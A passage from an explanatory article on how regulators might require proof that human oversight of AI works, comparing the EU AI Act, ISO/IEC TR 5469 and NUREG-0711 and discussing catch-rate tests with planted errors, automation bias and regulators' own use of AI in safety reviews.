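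A regulator might still find a basis in the Act for demanding numbers. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and to ensure they meet the Act's other requirements, which include human oversight. A regulator could argue that oversight that misses most errors isn't effective, and that the provider should have set a threshold for it. But Article 9 doesn't set that threshold. It requires only that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, without specifying who makes that judgment.

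TR 5469 instead sorts uses of AI into levels, starting from what the AI does in the safety system. The tank's AI is at the most demanding level if it can shut down the plant by itself, and one level lower if it only helps to diagnose faults in the safety system. It is lower still if it is outside the safety system but affects how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown. At the lowest level, engineers have isolated the AI so well that it can't affect safety.

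The guidance also sorts AI technology by how well engineers can show that it has the properties needed for safety. Existing standards are enough for the simplest models. A second class needs extra methods, such as additional testing. For a third class, which may include large neural networks, the guidance reports no known methods that would reduce risk enough, which leaves only the isolated use. Bye prefers to base the safety claim on conventional back-up systems, which is consistent with this restriction.

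For proof of safety, TR 5469 describes an overall argument that connects the chosen methods and test thresholds to a principle such as ALARP, but it is non-binding guidance. A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

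NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for reviewing the human side of a plant's design, comes closest to requiring proof that people can do the job. According to Stein's summary, applicants must justify each decision to automate a task, evaluate the monitoring work that the automation leaves for people, and demonstrate that operators can take control when the automation fails. The demonstration includes simulator trials with crews, and the results must meet criteria set beforehand.

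| | What it expects of human oversight | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop the AI | Suitable design and information, with no required catch rate |
| TR 5469 | A human supervisor may help, but may also add risk | An argument that the whole system meets a tolerable level of risk |
| NUREG-0711 | Operators can monitor the automation and take over | A justified division of work and a demonstration with real crews |

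Our hospital could probably satisfy Article 14 with good training, a clear display and a way to dismiss the AI's marks. A NUREG-0711 reviewer would want to see radiologists cope with the AI's failures. Even a successful simulator trial would not verify a very low error rate, because such trials use few crews.

### Should regulators require a measured catch rate?

The argument for requiring a published catch rate is that all other evidence about oversight is indirect. A stop button lets a person intervene but doesn't show that they will. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since warnings had little effect in the experiments described earlier. Publishing the catch rate would also give companies a reason to improve the operator's display and workload, which currently costs money without improving any score that buyers see.

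The company would need only a small test to check a modest claim. If operators catch all 11 planted errors, it can rule out a failure rate above 25% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, operators would have to catch all 299 planted errors in a larger test.

Opponents can reply that the number would be easy to manipulate. A company that chooses its own test could plant obvious errors, and its operators would pass. The people being tested might also change how they work. At the National Academies workshop, Tara Behrend described surgical trainees who performed unnaturally because they feared an AI-based training system would record their mistakes. Cristina Banks noted that rewarding workers for having no accidents can encourage them not to report any. If managers disciplined radiologists for missing planted errors, the radiologists might become overcautious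 and recall patients unnecessarily.

A more basic objection is that some decisions have no agreed right answer. A hospital can eventually find out whether a bone was broken, but it is much harder to say whether an official was wrong to accept an AI's assessment of an asylum claim. The official is also there partly because somebody should be answerable for the decision, and a catch rate doesn't measure accountability.

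These objections are good reasons not to set one pass mark for every high-risk AI. They are weaker reasons not to require a measurement wherever a company relies on a person to make its system safe and the AI's errors can be identified. An independent body could choose the planted errors, and results could be reported only for whole departments. A company that finds the measurement too expensive could still use the AI, but its safety case would have to show that the system is safe without relying on the person.

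One test at launch wouldn't be enough, either. David Bates, a physician at the workshop, worried that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. If an update cut the AI's miss rate from 8% to 4%, but the radiologists then failed to catch 30% of its misses instead of 15%, the joint miss rate would stay at 1.2%.

### When the regulator uses AI too

A regulator's staff may use AI to summarise a safety case, check it against the rules or flag weak points, which makes the review itself a hybrid human-AI system. Stein argues that such a review needs the same scrutiny as the systems under review, and that existing nuclear guidance covers how the regulator judges a plant's use of automation, not the regulator's own use of it.

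Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes, whereas a nuclear licensing review can last years. Stein accepts that this helps, since reviewers have time to think, several people look at the same application, and reviewers must give their reasons in writing. But each protection can become a formality. A reviewer can paste in the AI's reasons as their own, and each colleague can assume that another has checked them.

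Slow work also allows problems to develop gradually. Through the habituation described earlier, reviewers may start to assume that nothing is wrong whenever the AI flags no problem. Applications are so long that it is very tempting to let the AI check them for completeness. If the AI does the routine checks for years, staff may lose the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Stein also expects reviewers to consider fewer explanations once the AI has suggested a main issue.

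In our hospital's safety case, an AI might correctly confirm that the document reports a miss rate for radiologists, a confidence interval and a test plan, but fail to flag that the archive could be missing fractures that nobody had spotted. An experienced reviewer might have thought of this when reading the whole document, but not when reading a summary that listed no problems. If the hospital had drafted the case with the same AI model, that model could have introduced the omission, and using it again for the review would offer little protection.

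Stein acknowledges that there is very little direct evidence for any of this, because few nuclear regulators use AI for reviews on a large scale. His figures on harm come from faster work, such as controlled studies of clinical decision aids, in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 6% to 11% of the time. The evidence that slowness helps is also indirect, since it comes from experiments on risky choices. In one of these, time pressure affected choices involving losses but had little effect on choices involving only gains. His argument is a reasonable forecast from other fields, but nobody has measured how large the effect is in regulatory review, or whether the advantages of slow work outweigh it.

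Stein proposes that a qualified reviewer form their own view of the most safety-significant questions before seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers would do some work without AI to keep in practice, and a named person would be responsible for each judgement. He also wants regulators to track how often reviewers change the AI's findings, since a falling rate could be an early sign of overreliance. It could equally mean that the AI has improved.

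His proposal to insert deliberate errors and count how many of them reviewers find could separate the two explanations. A regulator receives too few new applications to learn much from them, but it could plant flaws in sections of old ones. It could randomly assign reviewers to work with or without AI for a year, and test both groups without AI at the start and end. If only the AI group found fewer flaws in the second test, that would be direct evidence of lost skill. Testing the AI group with AI as well, on flaws that the AI misses, would show whether its members had also stopped checking.
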